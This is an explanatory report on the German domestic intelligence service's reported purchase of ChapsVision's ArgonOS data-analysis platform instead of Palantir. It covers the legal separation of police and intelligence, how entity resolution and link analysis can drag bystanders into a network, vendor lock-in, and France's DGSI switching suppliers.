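# The German domestic intelligence service's choice of ChapsVision's ArgonOS over Palantir

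## The agency, the software and the two companies

In May 2026 the Süddeutsche Zeitung and the public broadcasters NDR and WDR reported that the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution (Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz, BfV), Germany's domestic intelligence service, had bought data analysis software from the French company ChapsVision instead of the American company Palantir. Neither the BfV nor ChapsVision has confirmed the purchase.

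The software, ArgonOS, links and searches large stores of data, much of it about people. Police forces in several German states already do similar work with Palantir's products, which have drawn criticism for years. Supporters of the BfV's reported choice hope a European supplier will make the German state less dependent on the United States. Others think the supplier's nationality doesn't matter. Clara Bünger, interior affairs spokesperson of the opposition Left party, called the swap "false marketing" in DW's *German intelligence offices snub US-owned Palantir software* (2026), because she objects to an intelligence agency merging and scanning masses of data with any company's software.

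### What the BfV does

The BfV looks for threats to the constitutional order that may not yet involve a crime. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) calls this role an "early warning system". Under Section 3 of its governing statute, the Bundesverfassungsschutzgesetz, the agency may collect information about efforts against the "free democratic basic order", meaning the core of the constitution (human dignity, democracy, the rule of law), or against the existence or security of the federation or a state. It may also collect information about spying and other secret activity for a foreign power, violence that endangers Germany's foreign interests, and efforts against the peaceful coexistence of peoples. In practice, the agency deals with political and religious extremism, terrorism and espionage. It also helps vet people in sensitive posts.

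The BfV had 4,649 staff in 2025, according to the *Verfassungsschutzbericht 2025*, the Interior Ministry's annual report on extremism and espionage. It received about €551 million from the federal budget that year, about €47 million more than in 2024.

The BfV gets much of its information from newspapers, leaflets, party programmes, websites and public meetings. This is called open-source intelligence (OSINT), meaning information from sources anyone can access, including social media. When open sources are not enough, the BfV may follow people, pay informants inside extremist groups, covertly monitor the internet and intercept mail and telephone calls. The BfV's *Information gathering* presents these methods as a last resort. Interception requires indications of specific serious offences and prior approval from the G 10 Commission, which the Bundestag's intelligence oversight panel appoints.

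The results go into files, the largest of which is NADIS, a database shared by the federal and state services. At the start of 2026 it contained 4,234,276 entries on people. Of these, 91.3 per cent came from security and reliability checks, such as those required to work at an airport or a nuclear plant or to own a gun, and around 368,000 had some other origin. Anyone may ask the BfV free of charge what it has stored about them, but they must point to a concrete matter and show a special interest, and the agency can refuse on grounds set out in the statute. As of May 2026 the BfV had not made a final decision on which data ArgonOS would access, so people outside the agency don't know whether NADIS will be included.

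The BfV works inside Germany under the Interior Ministry, alongside two other federal services. The Federal Intelligence Service (Bundesnachrichtendienst, BND), which is under the Chancellery, gathers information about events abroad that matter for foreign and security policy. The Military Counterintelligence Service covers the armed forces. Each federal state also has its own office for the protection of the constitution.

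### Why it has no police powers

The BfV cannot arrest anyone, search a home or order the police to do either, according to the Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution*. The police prevent and prosecute crimes and may use force, but they normally need a concrete reason to act, such as a danger or a suspicion that someone has broken the law. *Die Verpolizeilichung der Nachrichtendienste* (Roesch, 2025) explains that the principle of legality requires the police to pursue an offence once they learn of it, while the principle of opportunity allows an intelligence service to keep watching.

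This division is older than the agency. On 14 April 1949 the three Western military governors sent a "police letter" to the Parliamentary Council, the assembly drafting West Germany's constitution. The letter allowed the future government an office to collect and pass on information about subversive activities, but denied that office any police authority. The BfV's *Our history* gives the motive: "a new Gestapo was to be prevented by all means". The Gestapo, the Nazi secret state police, had spied on opponents and could also lock them up. The 1950 law on the new service repeated the Allied condition. According to Pütter, in *The Federal Republic's security services from the Cold War*, the law gave the BfV no "police or control powers" and ruled out absorbing it into a police authority.

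The rule predates the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, which people often name as a second origin. East Germany set up the ministry in February 1950, ten months after the letter. The Stasi did give Germans another reason to keep the rule. Saxony, which had been part of East Germany, wrote into its 1992 constitution that the state maintains no secret service with police powers.

The federal constitution has no such sentence. The Allied condition lost legal force once Germany regained full sovereignty. Ordinary statutes now require the separation, and lawyers disagree about whether the constitution does too. *Übertragung „operativer“ Befugnisse an den BND* (2025), a paper by the parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, traces how the Federal Constitutional Court has handled the question. In 1998 the court indicated that an intelligence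 service could probably not merge with a police force, but it left the point undecided because the case did not depend on it.

The court has been much firmer on data. It starts from the right to informational self-determination, which lets each person decide in principle who learns and uses what about them. An intelligence service may collect information early, secretly and on weak grounds, and the court accepts this because the service cannot act against the people it watches. If the findings flowed freely to the police, that protection would be worth little, because the police would be using knowledge they could never lawfully have gathered themselves. The court says the legal order does not provide for a secret police, and it holds that police and intelligence services may not, as a rule, exchange personal data. An exchange meant to lead to police action needs an outstanding public interest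 and clear statutory thresholds.

Despite the rule separating police and intelligence services, the BfV passes findings to police and prosecutors so that they can step in. This is part of its job, and Pütter calls it a "long-standing myth" that the German services only collect and process information. The rule matters a good deal for software designed to join databases, because a standing technical link between police and intelligence databases would make routine what the court allows only as an exception. When news of the purchase broke, the Interior Ministry was already planning a reform of the intelligence services that could let the BfV use AI and facial recognition software, the Süddeutsche Zeitung reported.

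### What a data analysis platform adds to a search

In an ordinary database search, an officer types a name into one register and gets back the entries under that name. If the same person also appears in an old surveillance report, a list of telephone connections and a company register, the officer has to search each system separately and work out by hand which entries belong together.

A data analysis platform automates this work. It copies or connects the separate data stores and fits their contents into one scheme of persons, vehicles, phone numbers, addresses and events, so that tables and free text can be compared. It then matches records that describe the same person or object, which is called entity resolution. Next, it shows links, such as two people using the same phone or a car parked outside a house on the evening of a meeting there. The analyst sees a network and can ask for the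 chain that connects two people who never appear together in any single database.

Entity resolution estimates the probability that two records describe the same person, and errors are more likely when the surname is common. For a rough calculation, suppose exactly one entry in a database the size of NADIS belongs to a suspect. The odds that a randomly chosen entry is the right one are about 1 to 4.2 million. A match on sex doubles the odds. Birth dates in a living population spread over some 25,000 days, so a match on date of birth multiplies the odds by nearly 24,000, even if typing errors spoil one true match in twenty. The odds are then about 1 to 90. If the surname also matches and only one person in 10,000 has it, the odds rise to roughly 100 to 1 in favour, but if one person in a hundred has it, they are about even, and a program that merged the two records would be wrong about half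 the time.

Wrongly merging two people's records attributes one person's history to the other, while failing to merge records of the same person hides a connection that the analyst was looking for. Links create a separate problem because they multiply with each step. If each person in the data has ties to fifty others, two steps outward from a single suspect can take in 2,500 people, most of whom have done nothing more than know someone who knows the suspect.

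Software can do all of this without artificial intelligence, since fixed rules can match birth dates and draw lines between phone numbers. AI helps with material that isn't already organised into fields. A language model can pull names, places and dates out of a thousand pages of reports and put them in the common scheme, or translate intercepted messages so that an analyst without Arabic or Russian can search them. Image software can find the same face or vehicle across many photographs. According to Antena 3's *Agenția germană de spionaj a refuzat gigantul american Palantir*, which summarises reporting by Politico, the BfV intends to use ArgonOS on both structured and unstructured data and leave the analysis to people. Heise online's *Digital Sovereignty* says the program can also research open sources.

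AI can also rank people or documents by how relevant it scores them. The ranking determines whom an overworked analyst looks at first, and if the model learned its scoring from examples, there may be no reason for a score that anyone can check. Franziska Görlitz, a lawyer at the Berlin civil rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), told DW that analysis tools in general, including ChapsVision's, are "black boxes" and that errors or discrimination in them could make people targets.

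### Palantir and ChapsVision

Palantir Technologies is a publicly traded American company co-founded by the investor Peter Thiel and run by Alex Karp. Its platform for police, intelligence and military users is called Gotham. *Palantir shares slide despite strong AI-driven revenue growth* (Mohanty and Panda, 2025) reports that the company had 911 customers in the third quarter of 2025 and took in about $1.2 billion that quarter, 63 per cent more than a year earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that government contracts remained strong but American businesses drove the growth. In Germany, Palantir's customers include the police of Hesse, Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia.

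The French entrepreneur Olivier Dellenbach owns and heads ChapsVision. He earlier founded eFront, which the asset manager BlackRock bought in 2019 for $1.3 billion. Left party members of the Bundestag raised that sale in questions to the federal government (Bundesregierung), which are printed with its reply, *Softwareankauf durch das Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz* (2026). Several French authorities use ChapsVision's software, including the domestic intelligence service DGSI (Direction générale de la sécurité intérieure), the BfV's nearest French counterpart.

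Palantir's German critics object that outsiders cannot see how its software reaches results, and that it takes in data on bystanders such as witnesses and drivers caught speeding. They also worry, according to taz's *Geheimdienst wählt Software-Alternative*, that a company so close to the American security agencies, with a Trump supporter among its founders, might leave a back door to German data. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told the tabloid Bild that he understands why countries want independent systems, but that Palantir's software has proved itself on every serious battlefield and he does not believe Germany can do without it.

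His answer is about performance. It does not address the fear of a back door or help the bystanders, who would face the same difficulty with any supplier.

### Digital sovereignty and lock-in

German politicians discuss this dispute in terms of digital sovereignty, a state's ability to run, control and replace the technology it relies on without depending on a foreign company or government. What this requires is open to argument. The federal government says it wants to secure control over data and transparency in every IT system, and on that basis it declines to rule any product in or out. Kelber, a former federal data protection commissioner, is stricter in *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat* (2026), calling for open systems that independent bodies can check and that are subject only to European law. A French company with closed software could meet the legal condition and still fail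 the others.

The ability to replace a system is the part a buyer most easily loses. Vendor lock-in means depending on one supplier because leaving would take too much time, cost too much money or lose too much data. It builds up through ordinary use, as technicians connect the platform to the agency's older systems, analysts learn its screens and save years of work in its format, and other offices arrange their procedures around it. Changing supplier then means redoing all of this while the daily work continues.

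Esposito and Egbert (2026), in *Palantir und digitale Souveränität*, explain why police forces knowingly take this risk. Their IT has grown over many years and become hard to manage, they are under increasing pressure to analyse data faster, and a ready-made platform promises to relieve both problems. Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026), in *Ein neues Betriebssystem des Staates*, argue that such software soon becomes indispensable to any authority that adopts it. In their view, the sovereignty problem arises regardless of the supplier's country, because a proprietary system changes how the police work from the inside.

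## The purchase reported in May 2026

### Selen's speech and the German partner

On 8 December 2025, five months before the reports of a purchase, the BfV's president, Sinan Selen, told the agency's symposium in Berlin that he saw no reason to break with the United States but wanted Europe to become more independent. A few days earlier, the Trump administration had released a security strategy that warned of "civilizational erasure" in Europe. Selen used Palantir as an example, saying Europe "must be able to generate alternatives" to the company's software so that it could select the best solution, according to the Reuters report *No need to 'break' with US over security policy* (Marsh, 2025).

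Selen also said that politicians choosing software should weigh what it contributes to security, how well it performs and whether it is "geostrategically correct", according to heise online's *BfV President Cautious on US Software, Urges European Alternatives*. He thought Europe already had companies that could build such tools, though they perhaps needed more support.

Selen named no supplier and announced no purchase, and some later coverage reported his words as firmer than they were. Schlung (2026) wrote in Politico's *Germany's spy agency picks French AI firm over Palantir* that Selen had said his agency wanted to rely on European alternatives. In the two December accounts, he asked for European products to choose from, which would still let an agency buy an American one if it were much better.

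ChapsVision was already looking for German customers by then. The interior ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia had considered replacing Palantir with ChapsVision in the state's police. In October 2025 ChapsVision (2025) announced a partnership with rola Security Solutions, an Oberhausen company that makes information management software for police and other security authorities. Rola was founded in 1983, has more than 350 employees and has been wholly owned since 2014 by T-Systems, part of Deutsche Telekom.

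According to rola Security Solutions' *rola and ChapsVision Announce Strategic Partnership*, ChapsVision supplies ArgonOS and continues to develop it, while rola adapts it to the systems of German authorities. rola's work includes providing adapters that bring an authority's existing data into ArgonOS, preparing templates for analyses, training staff and adding its own specialised modules. Another German company, SVA System Vertrieb Alexander, contributes experience in running complex IT for security authorities. An agency that bought ArgonOS on these terms would deal with German firms for much of the practical work, including the work that most directly involves its data.

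It is unconfirmed whether the BfV bought ArgonOS on these terms. heise online and taz both mention rola as ChapsVision's partner in Germany, but neither reports that rola signed a contract with the BfV or installed anything there. heise online adds that rola is also integrated into the Police Information and Analysis Network, which German police forces use to share information. This does not show that anyone has connected BfV data with police data. But rola may work for both police and intelligence services, and a company that knows both sets of systems could link them more easily if a future government wanted that.

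### The report of 13 May

The Süddeutsche Zeitung, NDR and WDR published their report on 13 May. The newspaper, citing the three outlets' own information, stated the purchase as a fact but wrote only that the BfV would "apparently" rely on a competitor of Palantir for data analysis in future. Its follow-up article, *Das kann das „europäische Palantir“*, was more careful about the decision, writing that the agency "is said to have" chosen the French software.

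The newspaper's first article identified the purchased software only as a ChapsVision product. The name ArgonOS comes from other accounts of the same research, including those by heise online and Schlung, so it has reasonable support but no independent confirmation.

People inside the BfV told the reporters that a test had ended successfully and that the software was ready for use, for example in counter-terrorism and counter-espionage. These insiders are well placed to know whether a test took place, but their verdict on its result deserves less weight, because nobody has published how long the test lasted, what data the BfV used, what counted as success or whether another product went through the same trial. They also have a reason to speak well of a system their agency has just paid for. Marc Henrichmann, who chairs the Bundestag's oversight committee for the intelligence services, told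 Politico that only operational use would show whether ArgonOS could keep up in the long run.

The accounts differ on whether the BfV has begun using the software. The Süddeutsche Zeitung described it as ready. heise online wrote that the agency was already using it within narrow legal limits, while Schlung reported that a full rollout had to wait for the planned intelligence law. All three accounts could be true if the BfV started with a small set of data or tasks, but no official has said so.

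The sources gave counter-terrorism and counter-espionage as examples, but the software may also be used for other purposes. According to DW, the BfV says it also needs such programs to monitor every kind of political and religious extremism. That would be considerably different in practice, because extremism cases can involve party members, demonstrators and their acquaintances, many of whom have no connection to violence or a foreign power.

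### What the officials said

When asked about the purchase, a BfV spokesperson said the agency regularly surveys the market to learn about companies and products, and does not comment publicly on matters related to its intelligence findings or activities. Deutschlandfunk (2026) reported a similar answer from the agency, which said it was in contact with many companies. ChapsVision declined to comment.

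None of these answers is a denial, but that doesn't confirm the purchase. If the BfV denied false reports and kept silent about true ones, its silence would reveal which reports were true. An agency that wants to keep its tools secret therefore has to give the same answer in both cases.

The Interior Ministry went slightly further, with a spokesperson telling DW that the choice of software depends on the technology available and what the tools can do, and that "there is no focus on a particular manufacturer". This is in some tension with heise online's account that the BfV wanted to send a signal against dependence on American suppliers, but the ministry was describing how agencies choose in general, and an agency could favour European products without favouring a particular manufacturer. The BfV has not publicly given a reason for the reported purchase, so the political motive is a plausible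 inference, mostly from Selen's December speech. The ministry did not answer taz's question about whether Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt thought the decision was sensible.

Two more outlets covered the story on 15 May. Schlung's article relied on the German reports for the purchase itself, so it is not a second source. It added the interview with Henrichmann, who said that "by choosing ArgonOS" the BfV was sending a signal for European digital sovereignty. His committee can receive secret briefings from the services, so his remark is the closest thing to an acknowledgement by someone in a position to know. However, he did not say he was drawing on such a briefing, and a politician commenting on a newspaper report might easily use the same words.

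The trade publication Intelligence Online covered the deal on the same day. The summary of its *ChapsVision signe à Berlin* (2026) calls the contract well funded, a detail absent from the German reports, but gives no amount or source. The English summary, reprinted in June beside Intelligence Online's *Palantir vs. French PM* (2026), states that the German service "has signed a contract". That claim may rest on separate information from the French side, where the publication has long experience, or it may restate the news of 13 May more firmly.

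### Whether Palantir was in the running

Most headlines presented the purchase as a contest that Palantir lost. In Politico's headline, the agency picked the French firm "over" Palantir, and according to a photo caption in DW's article, German intelligence services had decided against awarding Palantir a contract. Theatrum Belli's *Berlin se détourne de Palantir* went furthest, reporting that the BfV had rejected Palantir's bid, and named research by WDR, NDR and the Süddeutsche Zeitung as its source.

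The Süddeutsche Zeitung's article mentions no bid. It calls ChapsVision a competitor of Palantir and the purchase a decision for a European alternative, and it reports a test of the French software only. No available source shows that Palantir made an offer to the BfV, or that the BfV asked for one or compared the two products. The BfV probably made some comparison, since Selen had Palantir in mind in December and the agency says it surveys the market regularly, but it may have only read product descriptions rather than run a competition.

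Shortly before the purchase became known, members of the far-right AfD asked the government whether any federal or state intelligence service was using Palantir's software, or had tested, evaluated or piloted it in the past ten years. In its reply of 23 April, printed in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Möglicher Einsatz der Datenanalyse-Software Palantir „Gotham“ durch deutsche Nachrichtendienste* (2026), the government refused to answer, even in classified form, and said the refusal was neither a confirmation nor a denial. It did state that Palantir's systems play no role in the joint centres where police and intelligence services exchange information on terrorism and extremism. It explained that these centres are forums for exchange and that each authority uses its own analysis tools outside them, so the statement does not show whether the BfV itself has tried Palantir's software.

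Karp's remarks to Bild do not help settle the matter. Deutschlandfunk reported on 13 May that he had given the interview the previous day, before the purchase was public. He was responding to the general German reluctance to use Palantir's products and may not have known about the BfV's choice. DW reported his remarks under a heading about his anger at the German decision, which makes them look like a losing bidder's complaint.

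The BfV reportedly bought ArgonOS, a French product of the kind Palantir also sells. It is not known whether the BfV turned Palantir down.

### From June to December

On 8 June, members of the Left party asked the government in writing to confirm the purchase. Their inquiry, *Software-Ankauf durch das Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz* (Köstering, Bünger and colleagues, 2026), included 21 detailed questions about the software, the contract and the test.

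Before the government replied, ChapsVision caused some confusion about the purchase. On 16 June, the French prime minister announced that the company would replace Palantir at the DGSI. The next day, at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris, ChapsVision's managing director, Silvano Sansoni, said that he also wanted to reach an agreement with Germany, according to Boursorama's *Nous sommes en discussions avec tous les États européens* (2026). Yet the company had reportedly signed a German contract a month earlier. Sansoni may have meant a wider deal with other German authorities, or he may have been protecting a customer that does not want to be named. The BfV may also have committed itself to less than the May reports suggested. Boursorama's article also wrongly says that the German service "announced" its choice in mid-May, when the BfV had refused to comment.

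In its answer dated 7 July, the government refused to confirm the purchase or give any details of it. Its reasoning refers to the software "used" in the measure in question, but it is safer to read this as standard wording that repeats the question's premise than as an accidental confirmation.

Deutschlandfunk's *Bundestag billigt Reform der Geheimdienste* (2026) reported that the Bundestag passed the reform of the intelligence services on 13 November. The vote dealt with the legal hurdle Schlung had described, but no official confirmation of the purchase had followed by early December. The basic terms of the deal remain unpublished.

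| Detail | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| Price | No amount; Intelligence Online called the contract well funded |
| Contract partner | Unknown whether ChapsVision, rola or both |
| Tender | Unknown whether the BfV held one, and what it asked for |
| Dates | A "recent" purchase as of 13 May, according to the Süddeutsche Zeitung; no dates for the test |
| Licence | Unknown whether a full or a trial version, and for how long |
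| Users | No number |
| Data | Not finally settled in May; nothing published since |
| Operation | Unknown whether all data stay on the BfV's own servers, and who maintains the software from where |

Köstering and colleagues did not ask how many people would use ArgonOS or how long the licence would run, so even a complete answer would not have covered either point.

### How secrecy limits outside checks

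When a parliamentary question touches on secrets, the German government can classify its answer and deposit it in the Bundestag's document security office, where members may read it but not repeat it in public. In July the government ruled out this option, arguing that the information was too sensitive to accept any risk of a leak, even from a small circle of readers.

The government gave two main reasons for refusing to answer. It said that details of the software would reveal the BfV's technical abilities, and that the names of companies and products would show how the agency works and give foreign services a point of attack. The second reason has some force, because a hostile service that knows which program the BfV runs can search it for flaws or approach the supplier's employees. But the names of the company and the product had been in the newspapers for eight weeks. The argument is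 also much weaker for some other questions. It is hard to see how a foreign spy would benefit from learning whether the BfV held a tender, or whether an analyst can trace how the program reached a result. The government refused the whole list of questions on general grounds and did not explain what harm answering each one would do.

Public buyers normally publish a notice and name the winner, and losing bidders sometimes file complaints. The European Union's 2009 directive on defence and security procurement exempts contracts for intelligence activities from its rules. The BfV may therefore have been free to buy ArgonOS without publishing anything, and the absence of a public tender would not by itself suggest wrongdoing. Without those records, journalists must rely on people inside the agency, whose account outsiders cannot check against documents.

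The Süddeutsche Zeitung calls the BfV the first federal security agency to choose a European alternative to Palantir. This is also hard to verify, because the foreign intelligence service and the military counterintelligence service do not disclose what software they use either. The BfV can be called the first only among known cases. The statement also depends on what counts as an alternative. The German company rola describes itself as a long-standing partner of national security authorities, and its programs, like Palantir's, manage and link police information. The BfV's reported choice is new in that a federal agency has picked a European product that its makers sell expressly as a substitute for platforms like Palantir's.

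## ArgonOS and its use in France

### A company that grew by buying others

Olivier Dellenbach founded ChapsVision in 2019 to make tools for the financial sector, according to Exame's *ChapsVision* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. Much of what the company sells began at other firms. Tech.eu's *We are a very different company to Palantir* (2026) reports that Dellenbach has made 29 acquisitions since founding it.

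Several of these acquisitions contribute to ArgonOS (the company now writes "Argonos"). Systran contributed machine translation, and Sinequa contributed a search engine that large companies use on their internal documents. Deveryware makes tools for lawful interception and for locating phones, and En-Contact (2026) lists it and the interception specialist Elektron among the sources of data for ArgonOS. ChapsVision can therefore supply tools for gathering data about people as well as software for analysing it. The reports on the BfV's purchase mention only the analysis platform.

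Investors paid for much of this growth. In 2022, ChapsVision announced a first round of more than €100 million with the French public investment bank Bpifrance and the asset manager Tikehau Capital. It raised another €90 million in 2023, in a round that it said Qualium Investissement led. A third round raised €85 million when the company bought Sinequa, and Jolt Capital became a shareholder (ChapsVision, 2024). The three rounds add up to about €275 million, which matches the total reported by Tech.eu. ChapsVision (2026) reports a total of more than €350 million but doesn't break it down. The higher figure may include loans, or shares that sellers accepted as payment.

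ChapsVision says that European shareholders hold all of its capital. No non-European shareholder is publicly known, and BlackRock, which bought Dellenbach's previous company, is not among the investors ChapsVision has named. The company's statement does not cover whose money its investment fund shareholders manage. Its ownership could also change if it goes public, which it wants to do by 2030.

ChapsVision had revenue of about €200 million in 2025 and employs nearly 1,100 people, 450 of them in research and development. It says it is profitable. About 65 per cent of its customers are in France and 20 per cent in the United States, and governments provide a little under half of its revenue. Palantir's revenue is about nineteen times as large, based on figures in TechCentral.ie's *Palantir chief says France's digital sovereignty push 'backfiring'*.

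In 2022 Dellenbach aimed for €250 million in revenue within two years, which ChapsVision has still not reached. The current target is €1 billion by 2030, and the company's managing director, Silvano Sansoni, expects three quarters of the increase to come from acquisitions. That would mean buying firms with a combined revenue about three times ChapsVision's own, although Sansoni does not expect to finish integrating the existing businesses until 2027.

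ChapsVision also has an ethics committee, which Sansoni says can veto a contract or stop one already under way if the client's requests change. Marchandon reports in *ChapsVision says ethics panel can veto deals deemed risky* that the chair is Jean-David Levitte, a former French ambassador to the United States, and that the members include a former senior national security official. The committee must review contracts with countries on a confidential company list. It can also review cases involving members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that includes Germany, if the intended use looks risky. Because the list is secret, outsiders have little way to judge how strict the committee is.

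### From raw data to a network

Almost all public information about how ArgonOS works comes from ChapsVision. Even the fullest press account, Journal du Net's *ChapsVision* (2026), relies on the company's vice president for innovation, Eric Bourry. His description is good evidence of what the designers intended, but not of how well the software performs.

An authority first connects its data to ArgonOS. ChapsVision's *Argonos Data & AI Platform for critical business decisions* advertises more than 200 connectors, small programs that each read from a particular kind of database or file store. According to Journal du Net, ArgonOS can take in material including call recordings, satellite images, live surveillance video, GPS coordinates, emails and phone data. The software cleans this material and removes duplicates.

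Text and speech need more processing before analysts can link them. ArgonOS transcribes recordings, translates from more than 60 languages and extracts the names of people, organisations and places. From the sentence "Keller met Brandt in Kassel", for example, a program of this kind should identify two people, a town and a meeting. ArgonOS processes the data as they arrive, so a misheard name or a bad translation can enter the system before an analyst sees the material.

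Next, the software sorts what it has found into a common scheme, which ChapsVision calls an ontology. ChapsVision's examples include people, companies, events, transactions and addresses. The software has to merge records of the same person into one entry, using the kind of probability estimate described earlier. On its product page, ChapsVision gives no error rates for this step. It also does not say how certain a match must be before the software merges two records, or whether an analyst has to approve the merge.

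The result is a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and events. Bourry told Journal du Net that it can connect events that seem unrelated. Analysts can view the data on maps and dashboards and search it by meaning, so a query for "explosives" might find a report that mentions only "fertiliser and detonators".

Analysts can also search the data by asking questions in ordinary language. ArgonOS answers them using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search engine finds relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. This makes it easier to trace an answer to its sources, but the model can still misinterpret a passage, and the search can miss relevant documents.

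The software can also raise alerts about things nobody has searched for. ChapsVision gives an example from banking, where ArgonOS automatically flags suspicious loops of payments. In an intelligence service, the equivalent might be a first phone call between two people under observation. An alert can bring someone to an analyst's attention before the analyst has any questions about them, so it matters who writes the rules and how often anyone reviews them.

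ChapsVision says ArgonOS limits what each user can see and records every action. An oversight body would need such records to find out who searched for whom.

### AI models and the customer's own machines

ArgonOS uses AI to translate, transcribe, extract names, look for anomalies and answer questions in ordinary language. The translation technology comes from Systran, which ChapsVision owns. The written answers require a large language model, and Tech.eu reports that ChapsVision is not an AI model provider. In a September announcement, published by Decideo as *ChapsVision et Schwarz Digits s’associent pour renforcer l’autonomie stratégique des organisations*, ChapsVision and the German cloud provider Schwarz Digits describe ChapsVision's approach to AI models as open. This suggests that customers can choose among models from other firms. It is not publicly known which model the DGSI or the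 BfV would use.

In September, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told the news agency AFP that hiring non-American firms to run closed American or Chinese models was sovereignty in name only. Entrevue's *Souveraineté numérique* notes that he did not name ChapsVision and that Palantir has a commercial interest in the argument. His criticism would apply to ArgonOS only if a government customer ran it with a closed American or Chinese model, and there is no public evidence that one does.

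Customers can run ArgonOS on their own servers, including on a network with no outside connection. Biggs (2026) writes in *Germany chooses EU analytics company over US-based Palantir* that the system for the BfV runs locally and uses no cloud for storage or AI. He gives no source, and the German government has refused to answer questions about the installation. If he is right, any language model would also have to run on the BfV's own hardware, so the agency would need a model that its maker lets customers install and could not rent access to the strongest ones.

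No public test compares ArgonOS with Gotham. The French state weighed several candidates before choosing ChapsVision, but no scores are public, and neither is the BfV's reported test. Sansoni told the Financial Times that his company's algorithms, architecture and code are transparent and open, and that it does not want to be a "black box". If customers can in fact read the code, the BfV's technicians could check how the software reached a result, but people who appear in the data and their lawyers still could not.

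### An invented example

In this invented case, an agency receives an anonymous tip that someone is planning an arson attack on an arms manufacturer. The tip includes the person's phone number but not their name. An analyst enters the number, and the software links it through four data stores.

| Data store | What the software matches | People in the network so far | How a false match could enter |
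|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone subscriber register | The number to its registered holder, Jana Keller | 1 | The tip has a wrong digit, or someone else uses Keller's phone |
| Connection records | The five numbers Keller calls most to their holders | 6 | A father holds the contract for his daughter's phone |
| The agency's old reports | "J. Keller", seen at a meeting in 2023 with three other people, to Jana Keller | 9 | The report meant Jonas Keller |
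| Register of associations | "M. Brandt", one of those three, to a board member of a tenants' association with three colleagues | 12 | The board member is a different M. Brandt |

In the first scenario, every match is right. Keller is planning the attack with one of the people she calls, and the other three people at the meeting knew about it. Her other four contacts are her mother, her employer, a flatmate and a physiotherapist. Brandt's three colleagues on the board know him from disputes over heating bills. Seven of the twelve people in the network are therefore bystanders.

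If the old report meant Jonas Keller, who is no relation, then the three other people at the meeting and the three board colleagues have no connection to the tip, and the number of bystanders rises to ten. The analyst sees a group with an association behind it, but the plot involves two people.

Errors also accumulate along a chain of links. Say there is a 95 per cent chance that Keller really uses the phone, a 70 per cent chance that she is the "J. Keller" in the report, and a 90 per cent chance that the software has found the right Brandt. If these chances are independent, the chance that the whole path from the tip to a board colleague is correct is 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.90, or about 60 per cent. Unless the software displays how certain each match is, the link to that colleague looks as certain as the link to Keller's closest contact.

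The analyst can catch the mistake by opening the original report, which might describe J. Keller as a man in his fifties. That takes a few minutes for one link, but analysts will often skip it when a graph contains hundreds. Linking bystanders is a problem even when the links are correct, because a later search on another subject can bring up the physiotherapist as a contact of an arson suspect. The Constitutional Court addressed the legal weight of such linking by the police in its 2023 ruling.

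### What the DGSI runs

In May 2026, heise online wrote that the DGSI was already using ArgonOS successfully, and Theatrum Belli wrote that the French agency was already equipped with it. French and company sources support only part of what the two outlets wrote.

According to Journal du Net, the terrorist attacks of 2015 exposed how slowly the French services shared and connected information scattered across several systems. At the end of 2016 the DGSI chose Palantir's Gotham because no French product could do the job.

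Céline Berthon, who heads the DGSI, told a closed parliamentary hearing on 3 June 2026 that the agency had regarded Palantir's tool as temporary from the beginning, according to the minutes (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées*, 2026). Her predecessor Laurent Nuñez began looking for a French or European replacement in 2019, when, she said, none existed.

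That search became a programme called OTDH, short for *outil de traitement des données hétérogènes*, a tool for processing data of many kinds. The state opened the tender in 2021 and divided the work into two lots. ChapsVision won the first, for preparing data, at the end of 2024. In June 2026 it won the second, which covers modelling, security and visualisation, and includes the knowledge graph and the analysis built around it.

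When the German reports appeared in May, ChapsVision had won only the data preparation lot. Sansoni told Marchandon that the project awarded in 2024 was already operating, so the DGSI was probably using ArgonOS to clean and organise data while its analysts still used Palantir's software. The agency had probably also tested the analysis functions, since the tender ran in several phases. But the BfV reportedly bought ArgonOS for analysis about a month before the DGSI chose it for that purpose. The French experience could not yet show how the software performs in an intelligence service's daily analytical work, which is what a German buyer would most want to know.

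On 15 December 2025, a week after Selen called in Berlin for European alternatives, Palantir announced that the DGSI had renewed its contract for three years, covering the software, its integration and support. The company said the agreement would help the "transition towards French autonomy". At the June hearing, a member of parliament asked Berthon why her agency was still buying from Palantir when Germany had chosen ChapsVision. She replied that the new tool was still in development and that the DGSI could not risk a break in its ability to process information, so it had renewed for a limited time.

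Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced the switch to ChapsVision on 16 June. According to Le Grand Continent's *Qu’est-ce que ChapsVision, l’entreprise française retenue par Paris pour remplacer Palantir ?* (2026), the announcement came a few days after the Trump administration forced the American AI company Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its latest models. Lecornu said France could not rely on tools developed by foreign powers. Landauro's *French domestic spy agency ditches Palantir for local rival, PM says* reports that Palantir responded that its contract remained fully in force, and that the prime minister's office then said the change would probably take several years.

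Choosing ChapsVision to succeed Palantir did not end the DGSI's existing contract with Palantir. In September a French security source told AFP that the DGSI was still using Palantir's software while ChapsVision completed its own. No later public account reports that the DGSI has finished the switch.

In June Sansoni estimated that deployment across several ministries would take 18 to 24 months, and in July he estimated 12 to 18 months for moving the DGSI's systems. A 24-month deployment would end in June 2028, about six months before Palantir's renewal expires if the renewal runs for three years from December 2025. Saintoul, in *Renouvellement du contrat de la DGSI à Palantir*, also gives 2028 as the end of the contract. Marchandon, however, calls it a two-year renewal, in which case a 24-month deployment would outlast it by about six months and the DGSI might need another extension.

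### Why a temporary tool stayed for a decade

The DGSI has used Palantir's software, intended as a temporary measure, for ten years and will probably keep it until at least 2027. For most of that time, no one could start moving data to a full replacement. The search for one began after three years, and the tender opened two years later. The state then took more than three years to award the first lot and another year and a half to award the second.

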